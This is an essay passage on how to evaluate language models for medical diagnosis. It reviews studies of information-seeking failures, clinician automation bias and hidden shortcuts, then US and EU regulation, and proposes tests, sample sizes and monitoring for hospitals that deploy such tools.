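In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) had the models gather information themselves. They wrote 20 difficult blood-cancer cases in three rounds, from a first appointment to long-term treatment. In each round, 32 models saw a short description and could request more information, one item at a time, before giving a diagnosis and a plan. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 68.1%, and Llama 3.3 70B lowest, at 40.2%.

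The models obtained about 57% of the available information in the first two rounds and 26% in the last. In that last round, some requested only one or two items and missed genetic results that should have guided treatment. Models that obtained more information also scored higher overall, with a correlation of 0.69. This doesn't show that requesting more would have fixed the errors, because a better model may both request more information and make fewer errors with the same information. Rescoring every model with the complete record would show how much the missing information lowered each score.

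Braitsch and colleagues also describe the models as anchored on their first diagnosis. Of the first-round diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right, 66% were still not fully right in the last round. But 51% of the diagnoses that started out right also got worse, mainly because the last round required more detail. In one case, models correctly recognised that a bone marrow disorder had turned into acute leukaemia but lost marks for not giving its full genetic classification. Omitting the classification is a real weakness because treatment depends on it, but it isn't the same as sticking to a first diagnosis.

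These problems were rarely visible in the written reasoning. The researchers scored the reasoning of 17 models on a ten-point scale designed for doctors' notes, and 91% of the rationales reached the threshold for high quality. They found an error in the reasoning only 8.8% of the time. A rationale can make good use of every fact the model has and still omit the test the model should have requested. Models with better written reasoning did tend to be more accurate. The paper reports a correlation of 0.56 between reasoning quality and accuracy, although its abstract describes the two as unrelated.

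With members of the public, the loss of information can be much larger. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios to treat as their own illness. They randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, as a control, whatever they would normally use at home. When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, and did worse than the control group, whose odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. The groups did about equally well at judging how urgently to seek care.

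The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations. When they didn't, it was often because people had left out details. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 opened with incomplete information, and in 7 of those the person added more symptoms later. Even when a model named a relevant condition, many people didn't include it in their answer. The models' suggestions gave them little help in choosing, since only 34% were correct.

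The model was also partly at fault. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. An invariance test could have caught that fault. But a model that reasoned perfectly about whatever it read would still have failed many of these people, and no test of its reasoning would have predicted those failures. Neither scores on matching MedQA questions nor a version of the study in which language models played the patients predicted them. These results are the best evidence for judging a system by how well it works with the people who will use it.

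All three models are now old, and the participants were acting out an illness. Newer systems may also ask better questions. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a randomised study of 13,917 people in which AI agents carried out a systematic interview about symptoms before suggesting a diagnosis. These agents were more accurate than agents that let the user lead, and than clinicians who read the same conversations. Failing to ask therefore seems at least partly fixable. But they also cite a study in which prompting a model to gather more history lowered its accuracy by up to 11.3%, so asking more questions isn't enough by itself.

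### Doctors who work with a model

Giving good doctors a good language model doesn't reliably improve their diagnoses. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (2026) describes a 2024 randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through up to six vignettes. Those with a language model scored a median of 76%, and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. In a later trial on treatment decisions, which Brodeur and colleagues use for comparison, physicians with GPT-4 scored 41%, physicians without it 34% and GPT-4 alone 42%.

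Xing suggests that the physicians in the later trial may have been deferring to GPT-4, since their score was so close to the model's. That is possible, but two groups can get the same score with different answers. To measure deference, researchers have to look at cases where the model is wrong.

*Augmentation or erosion* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, along with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI system. The researchers had chosen the ratings themselves, making the first ten correct to build trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

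| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite evidence against it. Experience reduced it, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of these mammograms right. The effect may be smaller in ordinary practice, where doctors might learn to distrust a tool that is wrong 30% of the time. It also extends beyond radiologists. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice.

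An explanation might help because it gives the doctor something to check. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even an approximate explanation can make a doctor and a model more accurate together. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested this with 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 published cases with scans. One group worked alone. The other groups saw GPT-4's diagnosis by itself, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

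Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy the most, by 12.2 percentage points over doctors working alone. The bare diagnosis added 5.0 points and the ranked list 2.5, but either gain could be due to chance. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explanations help doctors find and correct a model's errors.

Their results on wrong advice don't support that conclusion. When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time if they saw step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% if they saw the standard output, which had little or no explanation. Those who saw the ranked list gave its wrong top diagnosis 80.0% of the time. These comparisons are rough because GPT-4 was wrong on only four of the 20 cases with step-by-step reasoning and five with the standard output, and not always on the same ones. Some radiologists would also have made the same mistakes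 unaided.

The explanations probably helped mainly by making radiologists more willing to accept good advice. Some of the gain may also have come from better advice, since GPT-4 got one more case right when it wrote out its steps. An explanation that raises trust in right and wrong answers alike will improve average accuracy as long as the model is usually right, but it offers much less protection when a shortcut fails.

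Evidence from live care is scarce. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a review of 4,609 studies of language models in medicine that found only 19 randomised trials using real-world data. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) reports a live-care trial of a chatbot called PreA. The researchers tested whether a classifier could tell notes by doctors who had PreA's help from notes by doctors who didn't. The classifier did little better than guessing, which they call compelling evidence that doctors weren't simply adopting the chatbot's assessments.

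If the chatbot usually agreed with what the doctors would have written anyway, copying would leave no trace, so a classifier's failure would mean little.

Rare mistakes would be just as hard to detect this way, because if doctors accepted wrong advice for one patient in fifty, their notes as a whole would look almost the same.

Sivanathan and colleagues describe a study in sixteen Kenyan clinics that counted harmful advice directly. The model's guidance agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, yet it included a harmful recommendation in 7.8% of encounters, most often about medication. Clinicians fully or partly followed that recommendation 59% of the time, which comes to about one encounter in 22 overall. Follow-up found that no patient was harmed as a result, so a trial that counted only bad outcomes would have missed the harmful advice.

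Doctors may find it harder still to question advice that arrives while they are talking to a patient. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), a randomised simulation, also reports signs of overreliance on a tool that makes suggestions during the consultation. It cites other work suggesting that doctors benefit more from a model when they have been trained to use one.

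### How a good average can hide a shortcut

A model that relies on a shortcut can have better average results than one that doesn't. In an invented example, a cue points to the right diagnosis in 380 of 400 patients and to the wrong one in the other 20. One model relies heavily on the cue. The other ignores it and misdiagnoses 10% of patients, regardless of whether the cue is right.

| | Errors where the cue is right (380 patients) | Errors where the cue is wrong (20 patients) | Total errors |
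|---|---|---|---|
| Model that relies on the cue | 19 | 14 | 33 |
| Model that ignores the cue | 38 | 2 | 40 |

A trial that counted total errors would favour the first model, and at this hospital that might be the right choice. But at a hospital where the cue was wrong for 160 of 400 patients, the first model would make 124 errors and the second would still make 40.

Counting total errors also gives every error equal weight. If the 38 errors are missed mild infections that clear up anyway and the 14 are missed collapsed lungs, the first model is worse even at the original hospital. Relying on the chest tube cue that Zech and colleagues discuss can cause a model to miss collapsed lungs, because untreated patients don't have a tube.

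Even a large trial may include few patients for whom the cue misleads. If it misleads for one patient in 200, a trial of 1,000 will include about five of them, which is too few to compare two models. Some studies also exclude the patients most likely to expose a problem. Sivanathan and colleagues' study of an autonomous primary care system, for example, left out patients with several unrelated problems or a very uncertain diagnosis. The system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of the 1,094 encounters in which its confidence passed a preset threshold, and in 87.0% of the rest.

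For someone who cares only about results, tests of a model's reasoning are most useful for choosing which patients to study. If an invariance test or a probe suggests that a model relies on a particular cue, researchers can recruit extra patients for whom the cue is misleading and report the model's results on them separately. Without the test, they would have to guess which of many possible subgroups to examine. The tests can also raise false alarms, because a cue that affects a model's answers on edited vignettes may rarely matter in practice. The results from the extra patients would show this too.

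Using a model to make decisions can change the patterns that made it accurate. In a well-known example, a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others. This was true in the records, because hospitals usually sent people with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment saved lives. A hospital could use the network to forecast deaths under its existing practice, but if it used the same scores to decide who needed intensive care, it would withhold the treatment that had kept the risk low for patients with asthma.

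Something similar could happen in an emergency department. If o1's accuracy at triage depended partly on the nurse's presumptive diagnosis, a hospital would keep that benefit only while nurses formed their own opinions. Once nurses began to consult the model first, the diagnosis they entered would reflect the model's suggestion and would no longer give it independent information.

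## The evidence a clinician should require

Before a hospital lets doctors rely on a model's diagnoses, it needs evidence about the model's results and how the model reaches them. The vendor can supply much of this in a written record of the tests it ran on the exact version for sale. Current rules require only part of that record, so the hospital has to ask for the rest.

### What US regulators require

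In the United States, much depends on whether software counts as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the Food and Drug Administration issued on 29 January, explains which tools fall outside that category. They have to meet four criteria:

- The software doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as X-rays or heart tracings.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms and laboratory results.
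- It gives recommendations to health professionals and doesn't replace their judgement.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

A tool that suggests diagnoses to a doctor from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values could meet all four criteria. It would be a device if it also analyzed the photograph of the urethritis patient's smear or advised the patient directly.

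For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers describe the intended users and patients, the data behind the software and the results of validation studies, including any patient groups in which the software's performance is untested. The output should also identify missing or unexpected information. Software for time-critical decisions can't meet this criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time for the review. The agency adds that automation bias increases when people have to act urgently.

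A vendor could probably meet the fourth criterion without providing a faithful explanation, even though the criterion seems to require one. When a simple program matches laboratory results to a guideline, the guideline is the basis for its recommendation. But a language model could display the same guideline beside an answer it took from a colleague's opinion. The doctor could check that answer against the guideline but wouldn't know how the model had produced the answer. Neither the criteria nor the advice on meeting them includes a perturbation test or a faithfulness test. The guidance is also nonbinding and doesn't describe the evidence the agency expects for software that is a device.

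### What European law will require

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on "high-risk" systems, which include emergency triage systems and many medical devices. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives examples of these triage systems, such as software that prioritises patients in an emergency department and chatbots that assess the urgency of a mental health crisis. These examples cover only tools that don't diagnose. A triage tool that is also a medical device would have to meet both sets of duties, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's reading of draft guidelines.

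None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as emergency triage and to 2 August 2028 for medical devices, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. A tool already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A hospital that buys a tool in early 2028 may therefore get one that never has to meet these duties.

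A Commission proposal of 16 December 2025 could also exempt medical devices from most of the Act. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, it would move them to a list of products to which very few of the Act's provisions apply. Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center notes that the Commission could later restore some of the requirements. The July regulation moved machinery to this list but did not move medical devices.

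If the duties take effect, the main provision on testing will be Article 15, set out on the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Developers will have to declare how accurate their system is and make it as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies. An invariance test would be a natural way to demonstrate resilience, but Article 15 doesn't name one and leaves the methods of measurement for later. Its provision on inputs designed to make a model fail concerns deliberate attacks, not a patient who types in capitals. Article 15 has no requirement on faithfulness. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions.

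### What researchers have to report

Medical journals often ask researchers to follow a reporting guideline, a checklist of what a paper should disclose. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) has 19 main items, divided into 50 subitems. Researchers should report the model's version, settings and prompts and, for a closed model, the date they ran it. They should also give the dates of the oldest and newest text in the training and test data, which helps readers judge whether the training data could have included the test questions. The checklist mentions the consistency of outputs but has no item on perturbation or faithfulness.

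Two older guidelines cover other kinds of study. DECIDE-AI (2022) is for early studies of AI tools in live care, and CONSORT-AI (2020) is for randomised trials. Both cover errors and how people use the tool, but neither calls for perturbation or faithfulness tests. Researchers could follow all three and still publish an accuracy figure that depends on a shortcut, because the guidelines mostly govern how researchers describe their tests, not which tests they choose.

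### A dossier for three kinds of use

A doctor who looks up the causes of painful urination needs less protection from errors than a patient whom a chatbot sends home. Clinicians should therefore require more evidence for riskier uses. In the table, each use requires its own tests and all those in the rows above it. A dangerous answer is one that could lead to death or lasting harm if someone acted on it, and clinicians should decide which answers count as dangerous before they see any results.

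| Use | Tests to require | Who runs them | What should stop deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background reference, with no decision about a patient | New questions without answer options; repeated runs; questions that contain a false premise | The vendor; hospital clinicians check a sample | The results can't rule out dangerous answers to more than 5% of questions, or the tool invents sources |
| Second opinion on a list of possible diagnoses | Irrelevant and decisive edits; a misleading opinion in the notes; image swaps if the tool reads images; doctors working with right and wrong advice; the hospital's own notes | The vendor, then an outside evaluator with unpublished cases; the hospital tests its own notes | The results can't rule out a miss rate above 5% for a dangerous condition, the tool fails more edited cases than doctors do, or it causes more serious errors than it prevents |
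| Triage or diagnosis without prior review | Incomplete histories; a larger test set for each dangerous condition; a trial that measures patients' outcomes | An outside evaluator and the hospital | The results can't rule out a miss rate above 1% for a dangerous condition, unnecessary emergency referrals exceed an agreed limit, or patients do worse than under current care |

The 5% and 1% limits are starting points and have no special scientific status. If a hospital knows how often its own clinicians miss a condition when they read the same cases, that rate is a better guide.

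A failed faithfulness test alone shouldn't stop deployment, because a doctor can still use an unfaithful rationale to check a diagnosis. But the vendor should present that rationale as an argument for the answer, not as a record of how the model reached it. In triage without review, nobody reads the rationale before the patient acts, so it can't serve as a safeguard. Evidence from inside the model is useful if the developer can provide it, mainly for identifying cues that need more testing.

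Incomplete histories matter most for tools that work without a clinician. Sivanathan and colleagues, several of whom work at the company Atman Labs, describe a 41-year-old woman who tells a triage tool that she has had a headache since the day before. She doesn't mention that the pain peaked within seconds, a warning sign of bleeding around the brain. The tool doesn't ask how quickly the pain came on, and it assigns her to routine follow-up.

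In a test with 1,000 simulated headache consultations, researchers cut the history to 20% of the full information. The share of cases in which models recognised that they couldn't yet decide rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%. An evaluator can copy this design by withholding one decisive fact from each case and recording whether the tool asks for it or sends the patient to someone who will. The test should also count unnecessary referrals, since a tool could avoid missing emergencies by sending everyone to the emergency department.

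The scoring also has to prevent a model from making up for a serious omission with minor successes. Jiang and colleagues describe a study in which clinicians wrote 184 scoring criteria for five difficult scenarios. Models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32.4% to 41.7% of those essential to safety. The gap is large, though five scenarios is a small sample. Jiang and colleagues propose capping the score of any answer that omits a safety-critical action, so that it can't score well however many other points it earns.

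If another model does the grading, the dossier should report its agreement with clinicians as kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. An audit of 21 judge models, cited by Jiang and colleagues, found that raw agreement was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa.

Most of the tests that bear directly on shortcuts don't come from a published standard.

| Item | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
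| Model version, dates, prompts and settings; agreement between graders | Published standard: TRIPOD-LLM |
| Intended users and patients; validation results, including untested groups | Published guidance: FDA |
| Declared accuracy | Law that doesn't yet apply: Article 15 |
| Incomplete histories; separate counts of missed emergencies and unnecessary referrals | Researchers' proposal: Sivanathan and colleagues |
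| Caps for unsafe omissions; agreement corrected for chance | Researchers' proposal: Jiang and colleagues |
| The three levels and their limits; required tests with edits, image swaps and misleading opinions; rules for retesting and monitoring | New proposal, not a standard |

### How many cases are enough

A vendor may report that its tool made no dangerous errors in testing. What this means depends on the number of cases. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent cases all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

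(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. With 60 clean cases, the bound is 3/60, so the result rules out only failure rates above 5%. It takes 300 clean cases to rule out rates above 1%, and 3,000 to rule out rates above 0.1%.

The cases have to describe different patients, not reword one asthma attack sixty times. The evaluator should run each case several times but count those runs as a single case, which fails if any run gives a dangerous answer.

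A large general test set can still contain too few cases of a rare condition to show how often a tool misses it. Suppose a hospital tests a tool on 2,000 emergency patients, and one in 500 has a torn aorta, so the set contains about four such patients. Missing all four would lower the tool's overall accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Even if the tool caught all four, its true miss rate could still be as high as 53%. (This figure comes from the full formula because the 3/n shortcut is too rough for so few cases.) The hospital would need about 30,000 ordinary patients to obtain 60 with a torn aorta. It is far easier to search for those 60 directly and report their results separately.

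Better overall accuracy doesn't guarantee better performance on dangerous conditions. Sivanathan and colleagues point out that the model in Brodeur's study outscored physicians but didn't include "cannot-miss" diagnoses significantly more often than they did. Some trials contain almost no dangerous cases. One study tested AMIE, Google's conversational diagnostic system, with 100 urgent-care patients after clinic staff had excluded anyone who needed emergency care. That was a sensible precaution for an early study, but the results can't show whether AMIE recognises emergencies.

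Small test sets can also reject good tools. A tool that really misses 0.1% of patients with a given condition has a 26% chance of missing at least one in a set of 300. Across ten dangerous conditions with 300 cases each, that chance rises to about 95%. With 1,000 cases per condition, the tool could miss up to four in each set and still meet the 1% limit, and it would pass all ten sets about 96% of the time. The evaluator has to fix the number of cases in advance, because adding cases until the result looks acceptable invalidates the bound.

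Few hospitals have seen 1,000 patients with a torn aorta, so several would have to pool their records. Simulated patients could fill some gaps, but only if the simulation is realistic. Sivanathan and colleagues propose checking whether clinicians can tell simulated transcripts from real ones, whether rare presentations occur as often as in real patients, and whether a tool's score on simulated patients predicts its score on real ones. The last check is the most important and probably the hardest to pass. Whatever its source, the set needs patients with unusual symptoms, such as a torn aorta that causes only back pain, because a tool's score on sixty textbook cases is weak evidence of how it will handle them.

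### Testing on the hospital's own notes

Local validation means testing the tool on the hospital's own patients before anyone acts on its advice. A shortcut that worked at the vendor's hospitals may fail at this one, as Zech's pneumonia network did in Indiana. Exam scores are a poor substitute for this testing. Jiang and colleagues cite work in which a leading model's correctness on exam questions only weakly predicted its correctness on real cases, and the ranking of models could reverse.

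The hospital can start with existing records from consecutive patients in a recent period, so that the sample isn't limited to clear-cut cases. Staff have to remove anything written after the moment when the tool would have given its advice, such as the discharge summary. They should also run the tool on each record with and without the diagnoses that clinicians had already entered, to see whether it is mostly repeating them. Clinicians then grade the answers against what the patient turned out to have, without knowing whether a doctor or the tool wrote each one.

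Patients the hospital misdiagnosed are easy to overlook. If a doctor diagnosed a torn aorta as muscle strain and sent the patient home, a search for "torn aorta" won't find that visit. The hospital should therefore also look for patients who came back, or died, within a month of going home. Misdiagnosed patients are among the most useful test cases because they show whether the tool would have caught what the doctors missed.

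Real notes also contain problems that vignettes leave out. For example, the urethritis patient's first laboratory report might show no growth, and a second report the next day might list *E. coli*. The second report replaces the first, but both stay in the record. Jiang and colleagues found no benchmark that explicitly tests whether a model recognises that a later report has replaced an earlier one. They also cite a study of 1,200 clinical documents in which models failed to preserve the original level of diagnostic uncertainty more than half the time, for example by turning a possible finding into a definite one. A hospital can use its own records to test models for both problems.

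After that, the tool can run silently for a few weeks, producing advice on current patients that their doctors don't see. A silent run exposes practical failures, such as missing uploads and records that arrive in the wrong order. It can't show how doctors will respond to the advice, so a second-opinion tool still needs to be tested with doctors using it. If the silent run reveals a danger to a current patient, someone has to be responsible for telling the doctor.

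### Retesting after updates

A language model can change while the product's name stays the same. The hospital's contract should require the vendor to keep the version fixed, to give notice before replacing it and to leave the old version available while the hospital retests. The hospital should also retest after changes to the hidden instructions, the search tool or the layout of its records, because rewording a prompt can be enough to change the model's advice.

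The retest should use the same cases as before, including every case that an earlier version failed, and compare the two versions case by case. Suppose the old and new versions each get 270 of 300 cases right. The new version may have fixed 20 errors and introduced 20 others, which would leave the overall score unchanged. If the new errors include a missed emergency, the hospital should keep the old version until the vendor has found the cause.

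Fixed cases gradually lose their value because a vendor that sees them can train on them. The hospital should keep some private and add new ones each year. Under the European rules, a significant design change ends the exemption for older tools, so a European hospital should ask the vendor whether it treats a new underlying model as such a change.

### Monitoring the tool in use

Once doctors start using the tool, the hospital should store each piece of advice with the model version, the information it received and what the doctor did next. Reviewing only the cases in which doctors rejected the advice would miss the errors they accepted, which are the most worrying, so clinicians should also review a random sample of cases in which the doctor agreed with the advice.

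Random review finds rare harms slowly. If one consultation in 1,000 contains dangerous advice and clinicians review 100 a month, they have a 30% chance of finding none in a year. The hospital can find more by also reviewing consultations with patients who return unexpectedly, whose diagnosis changes later or who belong to a group in which testing suggested a shortcut. A sudden change in how often the tool suggests a particular diagnosis is another reason to review its advice, although the start of flu season could also cause such a change.

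Monitoring also becomes harder as doctors come to rely on the tool, because their diagnoses no longer provide an independent check on it. One remedy is to have doctors record their own diagnosis before they see the tool's advice, at least in a random sample of cases. Article 15 of the EU AI Act addresses feedback loops, but only in systems that continue to learn after release. It doesn't cover a fixed model that reads notes influenced by its own advice.

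After a single confirmed dangerous miss, the hospital should suspend the tool for similar patients until someone has found the cause. If the tool triages patients without review, the hospital should decide in advance who takes over during a suspension.

### Checks on a single case

A doctor treating one patient can't reproduce the evidence in the dossier but can try a few quick checks, using only a system the hospital has approved for patient data.

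| Check | In the urethritis case | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Write down a diagnosis before reading the model's | Note "probably chlamydia, possibly gonorrhoea" | The doctor may still give way to a confident answer |
| Delete a suspected cue and rerun the case | Remove the referring doctor's suggestion of syphilis | Five unchanged answers are compatible with a change in up to 45% of runs |
| Change a decisive finding | Make the culture grow *E. coli* | A model can pass through learned associations alone |
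| Look for what the model didn't ask | Ask the man about discharge and testicular pain | The doctor may overlook the same question |
| Check the facts in the rationale | Confirm that the culture was empty and that chlamydia wouldn't grow on an ordinary plate | Correct facts don't show what produced the answer |

These checks are better at exposing a bad answer than at confirming a good one. They also take several minutes, which a doctor treating a possible stroke doesn't have. For urgent decisions, the testing has to happen before the hospital buys the tool.

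### Whether these demands are too strict

It may seem unfair to ask more of a model than of a doctor. Hospitals trust new doctors without testing them on 60 edited vignettes and counting how often their diagnoses change, even though doctors also respond to irrelevant details and can't always report what led them to a diagnosis.

The objection is right about the limits. A tool that misses 2% of torn aortas shouldn't fail if clinicians reading the same records miss 5%. The clinicians' miss rate is therefore a better limit than a fixed 1%, and they should take the same edited tests.

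Comparing models with doctors is less convincing as an argument against testing. Other doctors have supervised a new doctor with real patients for years, which gives a hospital much stronger evidence about her than exam results give about a model. A model's blind spot can also affect patients at every hospital that uses it, rather than just one doctor's patients, and an update can introduce a new one overnight. Models are also much easier to test. Running 600 cases in four versions, five times each, takes 12,000 prompts. A computer can run them all without fatigue, and each prompt can be run with no memory of the previous version of a case, which would be impossible with a doctor.

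Delay is a more serious concern. If a tool would prevent two serious misdiagnoses a month, twelve that it could have prevented would occur during six months of testing. Most of the delay would come from the clinicians' work. If three clinicians each spend ten minutes on each of 600 cases, they need 300 hours in total. Hospitals could share that work by building common test sets that they keep from vendors. They could also introduce a tool in stages, using it first for background reference while they collect evidence for riskier uses.

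Waiting to deploy a tool does the most harm where patients have little access to a doctor. Sivanathan and colleagues argue that no system should triage patients without a clinician until it has been shown to act safely on incomplete histories. That seems right for a city with several emergency departments, but in a village a day's travel from the nearest clinic, a tool that misses 3% of emergencies might still save lives if most people there now get no advice. The same tests would still be useful, because the people deciding whether to use the tool need to know which emergencies it misses. But they should compare it with the care those patients now receive, and they could reasonably accept a miss rate that a teaching hospital would reject.
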